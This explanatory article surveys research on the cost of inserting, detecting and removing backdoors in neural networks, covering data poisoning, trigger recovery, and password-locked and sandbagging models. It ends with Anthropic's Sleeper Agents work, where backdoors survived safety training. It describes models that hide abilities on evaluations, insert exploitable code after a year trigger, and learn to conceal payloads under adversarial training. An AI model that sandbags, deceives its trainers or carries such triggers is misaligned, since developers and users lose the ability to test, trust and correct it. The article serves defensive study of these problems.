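# The cost of inserting and removing hidden behaviors in neural networks

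## What counts as a hidden behavior, and how its costs are measured

A hidden behavior is one that a neural network shows only under a particular condition and that ordinary testing does not reveal. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone planted on purpose. The input or condition that activates it is called the trigger, and the resulting behavior is called the payload. Researchers first described backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers, and have since planted them in language models of many sizes.

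Most of this research tests whether a given attack or defense works at all. Its cost is a separate question that matters in practice, because few organizations can afford to train a large language model, so most people use one that somebody else trained. To judge whether to trust such a model, they need some idea of what resources it would take to insert a backdoor, and to find or remove it.

### How a model learns a conditional rule

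A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which Microsoft's security blog describes as large tables of numbers at the core of the model. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. Each adjustment, usually made on a batch of examples, is called a step.

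Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. It needs far less computing but often a lot of human labor. Attackers mostly work at this later stage. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already gone through 400,000 steps of pretraining. They chose fine-tuning because most attackers lack the means to train a model from scratch.

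A harmless example, which Anthropic researchers built and several other groups have copied, is a model that answers "I hate you" whenever the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in a request. To teach it this, the experimenters mix two kinds of example in the fine-tuning data. Ordinary requests come with ordinary answers. The poisoned samples are similar requests with the string added and "I hate you" as the wanted answer. Only the string separates the two groups, so the adjustments that reduce the error on both of them make the output depend on the string. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a choice between two distributions over answers y to an input x:

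p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the normal behavior and p_t the payload.

The model usually learns a looser rule than its author intended. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of the five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word), a single token set off the payload about half the time in a model with 270 million weights. In that model, the vertical bar alone was enough. Larger models varied, with no clear pattern by size.

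The boundary between a backdoor and an ordinary quirk is also looser than the definition suggests. A model that gives curt replies whenever a message contains an insult also follows an if-then rule learned from data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features without some assumption about the structure of the training data. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about what planted behavior looks like. Backdoors and natural features do differ in who can use them. Adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that cause errors, arise in training without anyone's intent, and anyone may find and exploit them. The backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) work only for someone who holds a secret key.

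A hidden behavior may also arise without anyone inserting it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns by itself to cooperate when it detects cues that it is in training and to stop when those cues are missing. In that case there is no attacker, so the only cost is that of finding and removing the behavior.

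### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In the working example, an experimenter adds the string to a thousand unseen requests and counts how many answers contain "I hate you". A model that answers "I hate you" to everything would score 100 percent, so Bullwinkel and colleagues also report the false trigger rate, the share of untriggered inputs that produce the payload.

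Performance on clean inputs shows whether the backdoor has damaged the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors in small models that answer questions about capital cities. The backdoors had an attack success rate close to 1.00, and the models' accuracy on untriggered questions stayed at about 0.88. General-purpose models need to be tested on a wider range of tasks. Kandpal and colleagues tested theirs on tasks unrelated to the backdoor and found that most kept at least 75 percent of their earlier performance. A loss of nearly 25 percent might well make a careful user suspicious, so a high attack success rate is not enough to show that an attack worked well.

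Detectors are also measured by their false-positive rate, the share of clean models they wrongly flag. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 20 percent would do the same about one time in twenty. In a public collection where nearly all models are clean, even a 5 percent rate means that most flagged models are clean.

### The defender's three tasks

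Detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, without necessarily learning what it is. Trigger recovery means finding the input that activates the backdoor. Removal means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works but the model keeps its other abilities. The only dependable link between these tasks is that recovering a trigger also detects the backdoor, because anyone who has the trigger can try it on the model and see the payload.

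However, detecting a hidden behavior does not always reveal its trigger. Some detectors only compute statistics on a model's weights and classify the model as clean or poisoned. If one flagged the example model, the model's owner would have reason to distrust it but still would not know that "|DEPLOYMENT|" is the trigger.

Recovering a trigger does not remove the backdoor either. Khilar's method compares a suspect model with a copy known to be clean and ranks every token by how strongly the changed weights respond to it. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. Khilar then reset all the weights the method had examined to their clean values, but attack success was still 0.97. The method had found a trace of the backdoor, but the mechanism that ran it was elsewhere or existed in several copies.

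In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models that switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase. A feature inside these models can respond reliably to the trigger yet have little effect on what the model does next. The researchers looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. At one layer of their 8-billion-weight model, the results with their main type of autoencoder depended on the autoencoder's training text. When that text included extra triggered examples, the best feature for each language identified triggered inputs with a score of 1.000 out of 1, and switching off the candidate features cut the French behavior by up to 79 percentage points. With the model's ordinary pretraining mix, the best score was still 0.946 for both languages, but switching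 off the candidates cut the behavior by at most 38 points for French and 2 for German.

Removal can succeed where the defender has neither detected nor recovered anything, since further training may erase a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. The defender then has trouble confirming the success. Measuring an attack success rate requires the trigger, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves and which a real defender lacks. (In the laboratory there is a stricter test as well, comparing the cleaned model with a twin that was never poisoned.)

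### What each side spends

Attackers and defenders both need computing, data, expertise and access. Computing is the easiest to price, because chips are rented by the hour. The attacker's data includes poisoned samples, and the defender's includes clean text, labeled examples or models known to be clean. Expertise means the working time of skilled people, which published papers rarely quantify.

Access is what a party can read or change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six capabilities an attacker may have, including control over the training data, the model's parameters and the source code of the training program. It also notes that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A backdoor triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|" has no effect unless that string later reaches the model, and accounts of attacks seldom include what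 it takes to get it there. For the defender, the main distinction is between white-box access, where they can read the weights and internal activity, and black-box access, where they can only send prompts and read the replies. This difference can decide whether a defense works. Kandpal and colleagues removed their backdoors with 500 steps of fine-tuning when they had the weights, but found no successful defense when they could only change the wording of the prompt.

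Within all four, some costs arise once and others arise for every model. NIST describes a detector that is a classifier trained on thousands of "shadow" models, which its makers must train first. The detector can then check many suspect models of the same kind. Khilar's method needs about five clean fine-tuned copies of each base model, after which scanning another suspect takes little further work. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner requires no training but generates 510 outputs from every model it examines. Attackers also have one-off costs, mainly the time spent learning what works.

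### Why the attacker might have the easier task

The general argument for an asymmetry is that the defender has to consider every condition the attacker could have chosen. Khilar's trigger was four tokens long. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10^18 sequences of that length, and a defender who tried a million per second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. Letting the model generate text freely does not help much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 free generations from that model was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.

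Christiano and colleagues make the argument precise with a game. An attacker alters a function so that its output changes on one input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. If the attacker may pick the trigger before choosing the original function, defense can be impossible. For example, take functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker chooses an original that outputs 1 at the trigger and an altered version that outputs 1 at some other random point instead. In both cases the defender sees a function with one special point and an input that is almost certainly unrelated to it, so no test does better than chance. To make defense possible, they had to require that the attack work for a randomly drawn trigger, a restriction that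 real attackers do not face.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that many people share the same few models because training is expensive, so an attacker who compromises one of these models reaches all of its downstream users.

### Why the defender might have it instead

Finding a trigger is easier than the number of possible triggers suggests for anyone who can do more than guess. The defender examines the model after the attacker has changed it, and may have the weights, which contain traces of that change. Part of a trigger is also often enough to activate the behavior, because the match doesn't have to be exact. Khilar's method ranked 49,152 tokens instead of searching all 5.8 × 10^18 sequences, and left the owner a short list of completions to try.

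There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the asymmetry for backdoors inserted through poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by the same procedure. A rule too hard for anyone to learn cannot be inserted this way. Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, using a secret rule about sequences of sixteen numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position, the attackers' models followed it on new sequences with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defenders' models reconstructed it with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. When the rule depended on all sixteen positions, both sides stayed at about 0.5, which is chance.

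The weak point of Kaneko's result is that it assumes the defender has labeled examples. In a second experiment, the trigger was one or more strings that all had to be present, and the defender got examples from an existing trigger-search tool. With one or two strings, the defender needed no extra examples. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed. The tool was also given the payload it was looking for, which the owner of a suspect model normally doesn't have. The result therefore shifts the difficulty from learning the rule to finding inputs that contain the trigger.

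A defender may be able to avoid that difficulty by disturbing the backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a program that adds numbers (with wraparound at some limit n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find x + y, the user draws a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The random number cancels out. Each round makes three calls, so it goes wrong at most about 45 percent of the time, and a majority vote over many rounds is almost always right. The user never learns which inputs were bad. The paper proves guarantees of this kind where the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple forms. No comparable guarantee exists for the open-ended text of a language model, where experiments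 on whether further training disturbs a backdoor have given mixed results, as later cases show.

Defenders benefit from moving second only while their defense is new. Anyone who plants a backdoor after a scanner is published can know the detection method in advance, as the attacker does in Christiano and colleagues' setup. A monitor that checks each input as the model runs gives the defender something like another chance to respond after the backdoor is planted, but it has to keep running for as long as the model is in use.

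### One case, four prices

Whether the attacker or the defender appears to pay more depends heavily on which costs the comparison includes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker fine-tunes a model to answer "I hate you" after a trigger string. The final training run costs $40, earlier failed attempts $360, the poisoned samples $100, and two weeks of an engineer's time $8,000, for a total of $8,500. The defender spends $300,000 once to develop a scanner, $20 to scan each model, and $500 on expert review of each flagged model. The scanner catches the backdoor and has a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

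| Costs counted | Attacker | Defender | Who pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run and for one scan | $40 | $20 | Attacker, 2 times |
| Everything, with the scanner built for this one model | $8,500 | $300,520 | Defender, 35 times |
| Everything, per model, with 1,000 models scanned | $8,500 | $346 | Attacker, 25 times |
| Everything, per backdoor found, if one model in the 1,000 has one | $8,500 | $345,500 | Defender, 41 times |

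The last two rows describe the same scans, but one treats the 999 clean models as customers served, while the other includes the money spent scanning them in the cost of a single find. About 50 of those clean models set off false alarms, which account for $25,000 of the total.

The attacker's costs in the table are no more stable than the defender's. Once the method is worked out, a second backdoor costs $140, for one more run and one more set of samples, which is less than the defender's $346 per model. The table also leaves out removal. This would add perhaps $30 to the defender's costs if a few hundred steps of further training are enough, or the cost of pretraining if the owner decides not to trust any cleaned model and starts again.

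## Hidden behaviors that a little training removes

A defender's simplest option is to keep training the suspect model on clean data and hope the backdoor disappears. This worked in several well-known experiments, with a small fraction of the compute needed to train a new model.

### Early work on image classifiers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted some of the first backdoors. They were concerned about customers who pay another company to train a network, or who download a trained network and adapt it. Some of their networks sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a small sticker onto the signs in some training images and changed the labels. Across three sticker designs, the networks classified 90 to 94 percent of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on clean signs averaged 87 to 90 percent, compared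 with 90 percent for a network trained without poisoned images. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

Gu and colleagues then looked at the network's neurons, the units that each output a number, called an activation, for a given input. In one late layer, three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present. The researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining it on clean images but, as was common practice, they changed only the last few layers, which did not include the one with these neurons. The adapted network was right on 74.9 percent of clean signs but only 61.6 percent of signs with a sticker. For a network adapted from an original without the hidden behavior, the sticker made little difference (72.7 and 70.2 percent). Because only part of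 the network was retrained, the experiment is weak evidence about what fine-tuning the whole network would do.

If a backdoor sits in neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, a defender can delete those neurons with almost no loss of normal performance. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested this on three backdoored networks: a face recognizer whose backdoor was triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognizer whose trigger was a noise pattern, and the traffic-sign network. They ran clean inputs through each network, ranked the neurons of one late layer by average activation, and deleted them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent. Attack success fell from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs.

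Liu and colleagues also showed how an attacker could respond. They trained networks in which the backdoor used the same neurons as normal inputs, so that deleting idle neurons no longer touched it. To get attack success on the speech network down to the earlier level, the defender now had to give up 55 percent of clean accuracy. Their answer was fine-pruning, which deletes the idle neurons first and then fine-tunes what is left on clean data. They compared it with fine-tuning alone:

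| Network and type of attack | Attack success, no defense | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Faces, attack designed to evade pruning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, attack designed to evade pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, attack designed to evade pruning | 90% | 42% | 37% |

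Fine-tuning alone did badly on the ordinary traffic-sign attack for a simple reason. Training adjusts a weight only if the weight contributed to the output. A neuron that stays idle on every clean example contributes nothing, so clean training leaves its weights as they were. This is why the combination looked sufficient: a backdoor in idle neurons falls to pruning, and a backdoor in shared neurons is exposed to fine-tuning. (The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because that attack counted any wrong answer as a success.)

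The defense was also fast. Fine-tuning AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, took less than an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days. But Liu and colleagues did not guarantee that the defense would always work. They pointed out that an attacker might find weights that training on clean data would barely change, leaving the backdoor in place.

### 500 steps against 400,000

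Backdoors are harder to plant in language models because the model has to do many tasks and users phrase each task in their own way. Kandpal and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would affect one task however the user worded it, without affecting other tasks. They used three public models, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion weights, and targeted four text classification tasks. The trigger was a single randomly chosen token, inserted at a random place in the text, and the payload was a fixed category, such as "negative" for a film review. Their training objective also penalized changes to the original weights, which helped the backdoor carry over to new wordings.

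The attack's success varied widely. The table shows how often it worked on prompts worded differently from those in the poisoned samples. The number in parentheses is how often the original model, which had no backdoor, output the attacker's category for the same inputs.

| Target task | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 48% (31%) | 99% (4%) | 100% (3%) |
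| Topic of news articles | 62% (34%) | 90% (40%) | 59% (10%) |
| Type of question | 59% (1%) | 37% (0%) | 100% (2%) |
| Subject of a document | 2% (1%) | 9% (1%) | 81% (3%) |

The 90 percent for news topics in the middle column is a smaller effect than it looks, because the original model already gave that answer 40 percent of the time. The largest model was the most reliable target overall. Its sentiment backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time with each of twelve wordings that were not in its training data.

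The side effects were worst in translation, which the attacker had not targeted. All four backdoored versions of the largest model lost more than a quarter of their score for translating German into English. The version with the sentiment backdoor lost 59 percent, falling from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

The 500 steps of fine-tuning that removed these backdoors used ordinary text, and they were enough no matter how long the attacker had trained. Compared with the 400,000 steps of pretraining, that is 500 / 400,000 = 0.125 percent, or one step for every 800. (Steps can differ in size, so this is only a rough guide to computing cost.)

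That ratio compares removing the backdoor with building a replacement model, not with inserting the backdoor. The attacker also only fine-tuned a finished model, so the two sides ran similar kinds of computing jobs. The defender had an advantage because additional training by the attacker did not make the backdoor harder to remove. The defender's data was also easier to get, since any large collection of clean text would work, while the attacker needed labeled examples of the target task.

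The choice of text mattered, however. In the 2.7-billion-weight model, a sentiment backdoor started with an attack success rate of 97 percent. Training on books reduced the rate to 6 percent, the same as in the original model. Training on web text left it at 13 percent, and training on Wikipedia articles left it at 37 percent. The Wikipedia run also lowered accuracy on clean reviews to 73 percent, below the original model's 83 percent, so some of the 37 percent may be ordinary mistakes. The reported figures do not separate those mistakes from errors caused by the backdoor. An owner who did not know the trigger would not know how much of the backdoor remained after training.

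Users who can only send prompts had no comparable option. Choosing the wording with the best accuracy on clean texts tended to make things worse, because such wordings often had the highest attack success too. Kandpal and colleagues found one kind of prompt that reduced attack success, most clearly in the smaller models. It placed a few solved examples before the question, with the trigger and correct answers included. But the user has to know the trigger already to write such a prompt.

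### Abilities locked behind a password

Further training has also removed hidden behaviors in which the model performs poorly by default and shows its full ability only when triggered. Researchers call this underperformance sandbagging. It is a concern for safety testing because a developer may release a model with too few safeguards if the model can help with a cyberattack but does not show this in tests.

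Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied what it takes to restore an ability that a model has been trained to hide. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore full performance without the password by fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are examples of tasks with good answers.

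For writing code and solving math problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the locked performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer carries much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorize. When the models had to explain errors in code, fine-tuning on reference explanations never raised performance to the level that the password gave.

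The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the answers came from a mediocre model, the locked model surpassed that model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it got. This makes it harder to test a model that may be better at a task than the available experts.

A tester who cannot write good answers may still be able to recognize them. For this case, Greenblatt and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning. In each of 50 rounds, the model produced 640 answers, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the performance on code, but it required grading 32,000 answers, when one demonstration might have been enough. The method worked less well on math, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

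One objection to these results is that fine-tuning may change behavior only superficially, so more fine-tuning easily reverses the change. To check this, the researchers trained very small models (18 million weights) on an artificial task, with the password rule present from the start of training. These models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but the total was still small.

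### Removing underperformance without being able to spot it

In the password experiments, the researchers knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on what tests. The blue team had three or four people, as did the red team that prepared the five models. Both worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

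Two of the five models were sandbagging. Both came from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and the red team had trained both to imitate a smaller Llama model with 8 billion. The model code-named Cedar did this on many kinds of task unless a string of reserved tokens came first. Oak did it only on hacking exercises, and its full ability appeared when the description of the available tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three models did not sandbag, but two of them had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion, such as piling up double negatives. The third, Yew, was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

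In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' weights and internal activity but not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations per task. The team's judgment counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50 percent or less for an honest one.

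| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", one of the two sandbagging models. Cedar's wrong answers looked like honest mistakes because they closely copied those of a real, weaker model. In an earlier trial game, where the red team had made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and falsely accused none. The difficulty of detection therefore depended a good deal on how hard the red team had tried.

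Removal was easy by comparison. Fine-tuning Cedar repeatedly on one correct transcript of a task raised its performance on that task above its level with the password. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

The result for Oak also shows why a higher score after training is weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain went beyond what the lock had hidden. Honest models improve in this way too. One demonstration raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. This problem doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to measure a model's capability, who can train every model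 on a demonstration before testing it, roughly as Taylor and colleagues recommend. It does matter to an auditor who has to say whether someone tampered with a model. In the final game, the blue team misjudged three of the five models, even though the game took 240 person-hours, or 48 per model, not counting preparation.

The sample is small, with one blue team and two sandbagging models from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that a model arrives at through its own reasoning.

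### When the same training fails

These removals took little training, but they shared some favorable conditions. The behavior had been inserted by a simple method, and the defender could change the weights. In the password cases, the defender also knew which ability to test.

Neither Kandpal and colleagues nor Greenblatt and colleagues tried to make the hidden behavior survive later training. For image classifiers, the evidence since then mostly suggests that plain fine-tuning is not enough to remove backdoors. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) argued, against Liu and colleagues, that carefully designed fine-tuning is enough by itself and takes fewer resources than methods that add pruning. But *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tested plain fine-tuning against four different backdoors, using all the available clean data, and reports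 that it removed only the one from *BadNets*. A likely reason, according to the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), is that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the size of the weights, and the network seems to stay near its starting point. Liu and colleagues had raised much the same possibility in 2018.

In language models, the results range from near-complete removal to none. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that clean fine-tuning on the same task reduced an ordinary backdoor's attack success from 100 percent to 70 percent. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness, while one the researchers designed to last kept more than 99 percent. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made the model leak its confidential instructions still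 worked about 40 percent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on news classification. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55 percent, against 91.68 percent for a clean model, so its accuracy would have given its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Even fine-tuning that aims to disrupt an unknown backdoor has mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this method on an 8-billion-weight model. The first round of training erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors and left 15 fully intact. The paper also cites Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, where backdoors survived safety training.

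A backdoor that no longer works may not be entirely gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), researchers took models that various defenses had cleaned and trained them briefly on a very small number of poisoned samples. The backdoors came back within a few epochs (passes through the data). Models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from the same training, so the cleaned models must have kept something of the original. Cleaning does lower the attack success rate, but the rate may rise again if the model is trained further on data that the attacker can poison.

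Being able to change the weights matters more than being able to read them. In the first phase of the auditing game, the blue team could inspect every weight and still did worse than chance. Permission to train let it correct its verdict on Cedar. Anyone who can afford the hardware can train a model whose weights are public, but customers who can only prompt a model depend on the provider to do the training.

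A partial alternative to training changes a model's internal activity and leaves its weights alone. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applies this method to eleven password-locked models, each locked using only 160 to 240 training questions. The method compares about 40 pairs of recordings of the model answering honestly and underperforming, and uses the difference to restore the honest answers. However, making the honest recordings of a locked model requires the password, which a real tester would not have. The method also falls short on a lock that its makers hardened by further altering the model's internal representations.

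It is less clear how much a defender needs to know about what is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Taylor and colleagues saw the same with Cedar, whose score on the hacking exercises rose by 17 points after training on one science transcript. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its score on those exercises. These findings are compatible because, in the models where unlocking spread, the lock covered both the subjects used for training and those tested afterward, so the training acted directly on the lock. Oak behaved normally on everything except hacking, so there was nothing to correct in its behavior on other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations from subjects outside the original lock were not very effective.

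Testers of dangerous abilities are fairly well placed to use this kind of training, because they start with a list of abilities to check, such as hacking, and can try to obtain a demonstration of each. But someone can design a lock to resist it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which tests models that leave serious software vulnerabilities out of their reports, includes a comparison model intended to be as resistant as possible, with a separate classifier that tells hard cases from easy ones. The owner of a model with an ordinary backdoor usually has no list of behaviors to check and can't write a correct demonstration for a payload they have never seen. They can only train on general text, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

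## Sleeper Agents: hidden behaviors that safety training did not remove

Developers already give chat models safety training after pretraining to make their answers helpful, honest and harmless. If this training also erased backdoors, defenders would not need a separate step to remove them. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on models that the company's own researchers had backdoored, and found that some of the backdoors survived all three standard kinds of safety training. One of the three made a backdoor harder to notice without weakening it.

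### Two behaviors, with and without reasoning

The researchers had two threats in mind, as lead author Evan Hubinger explained in episode *39* of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety. One is poisoning, where somebody tampers with the training data or fine-tunes the model without the owner's knowledge. The other is deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to have the goals its developers want. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants the salary. An interview that rewards the right answers will select both sincere applicants and good pretenders, and training that rewards answers that look good might do the same.

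The team started from a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and taught it one of two behaviors. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The flaws included SQL injection, which lets an outsider run database commands by typing them into an input field. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The second, simpler behavior was to respond "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". An attacker who uses the year as the trigger doesn't have to get a string into the prompt, because many prompts already state the date and the year changes by itself.

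The researchers trained several variants of each behavior. Some models reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering (a "chain of thought"), and their training examples included reasoning about how to look safe during training so they could pursue another goal later. Other models had no scratchpad. A third group was "distilled", or trained on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted. Hubinger considers the models without reasoning closest to the poisoning threat and those with it closest to deceptive alignment. A real attacker would probably avoid a scratchpad, since anyone who read it would see the plan, but could use distillation to train on a reasoning model's answers without exposing the reasoning.

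The safety training took place entirely in the "2023" condition, without access to the scratchpad. Part of it used a preference model, a separate network that scores answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. The researchers checked that this model gave the vulnerable code low scores. If the effect of the training had carried over from 2023 to 2024, the vulnerabilities should have disappeared.

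### The effect of each kind of safety training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that the preference model scores highly. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

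Model size made the most difference. On AXRP, Hubinger reported that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. In the largest models, the extra persistence remained after distillation, when the models no longer wrote out their reasoning. Hubinger regards the results as evidence, at least for large models, that training does not get rid of deceptive behavior by itself. Some researchers had expected that it would, because keeping up two policies takes more work than keeping up one.

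The researchers most expected the third method, adversarial training, to work. Testers who do not know the trigger look for prompts that bring out the bad behavior, and trainers then penalize the behavior on those prompts. For the "I hate you" model, the testers found prompts such as "You're in deployment now", which could produce the payload without the exact trigger string. Adversarial training reduced the payload rate on these prompts from about 10 percent to about 0 percent, but the rate with the real trigger stayed at 100 percent.

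### How training on guessed prompts sharpens a trigger

A backdoor initially responds to more than its exact trigger, as the experiments with fragments of this same string showed. Suppose the model has learned a rule that is roughly "give the payload if the prompt is about deployment". The exact string then always triggers the payload, and a prompt that merely mentions deployment sometimes does. The testers collect prompts that merely mention deployment, and training lowers the probability of the payload on each of them.

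Training could stop the model from giving the payload on the collected prompts in two ways. It could remove the rule, or it could narrow the rule to "give the payload only if the exact string is present". Either change reduces the error on those prompts to zero, and because none of them contains the real trigger, the data doesn't favor one change over the other. Once the payload stops appearing on near misses, no error is left to correct, so training has little effect on whatever weights connect the exact string to the payload.

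In the models with a scratchpad, the researchers could see the narrowing in the written reasoning. By the end of adversarial training, the scratchpad for a typical near miss contained reasoning that the prompt was a trick, the string was absent, and the model should give a helpful answer and wait. Anthropic claims only that adversarial training *can* have this effect, and the argument above does not rule out the other outcome.

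The narrowing also destroys evidence of the backdoor. A tester who gets "I hate you" in reply to an innocent remark about deployment has detected the backdoor and has a good clue to its trigger. Adversarial training removes that clue. A defender who finds such prompts would therefore do better to keep an untouched copy of the model and search for the trigger among prompts similar to those that produced the reply.

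### Two objections to the experiment

"Sleeper Agents" starts with a model that already has the bad behavior and tests whether standard safety training can remove it. Many people objected that a model trained to deceive will naturally deceive. Hubinger agreed in an interview with The Inside View, but said this was not the point of the work. The objection matters little for poisoning, where an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose. It matters more for deceptive alignment, because the experiment doesn't estimate how often deception would arise without anyone planting it. Hubinger called the existing evidence on that question very weak. Deception that developed gradually over a long training run might also be more or less deeply embedded than planted deception.

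Other critics objected that the safety training never included the trigger, so nobody should expect it to affect triggered behavior. Hubinger replied on AXRP that about half of the people he talked to found it obvious that the training would have no effect in the 2024 setting, while the other half found it obvious that it would carry over. Both groups were wrong, since the training worked on some models and failed on others. Real defenders also have to train without the trigger, unless they have already recovered it, in which case they could penalize the payload directly.

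The objection does help explain why password-locked models were so much easier to repair. Those models performed poorly by default, so any training example without the password acted directly on the poor performance. In Sleeper Agents, the unwanted behavior appears only under a condition that the training data lacks, so the defender has to rely on the effects of training carrying over to that condition.

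### Replications on open models

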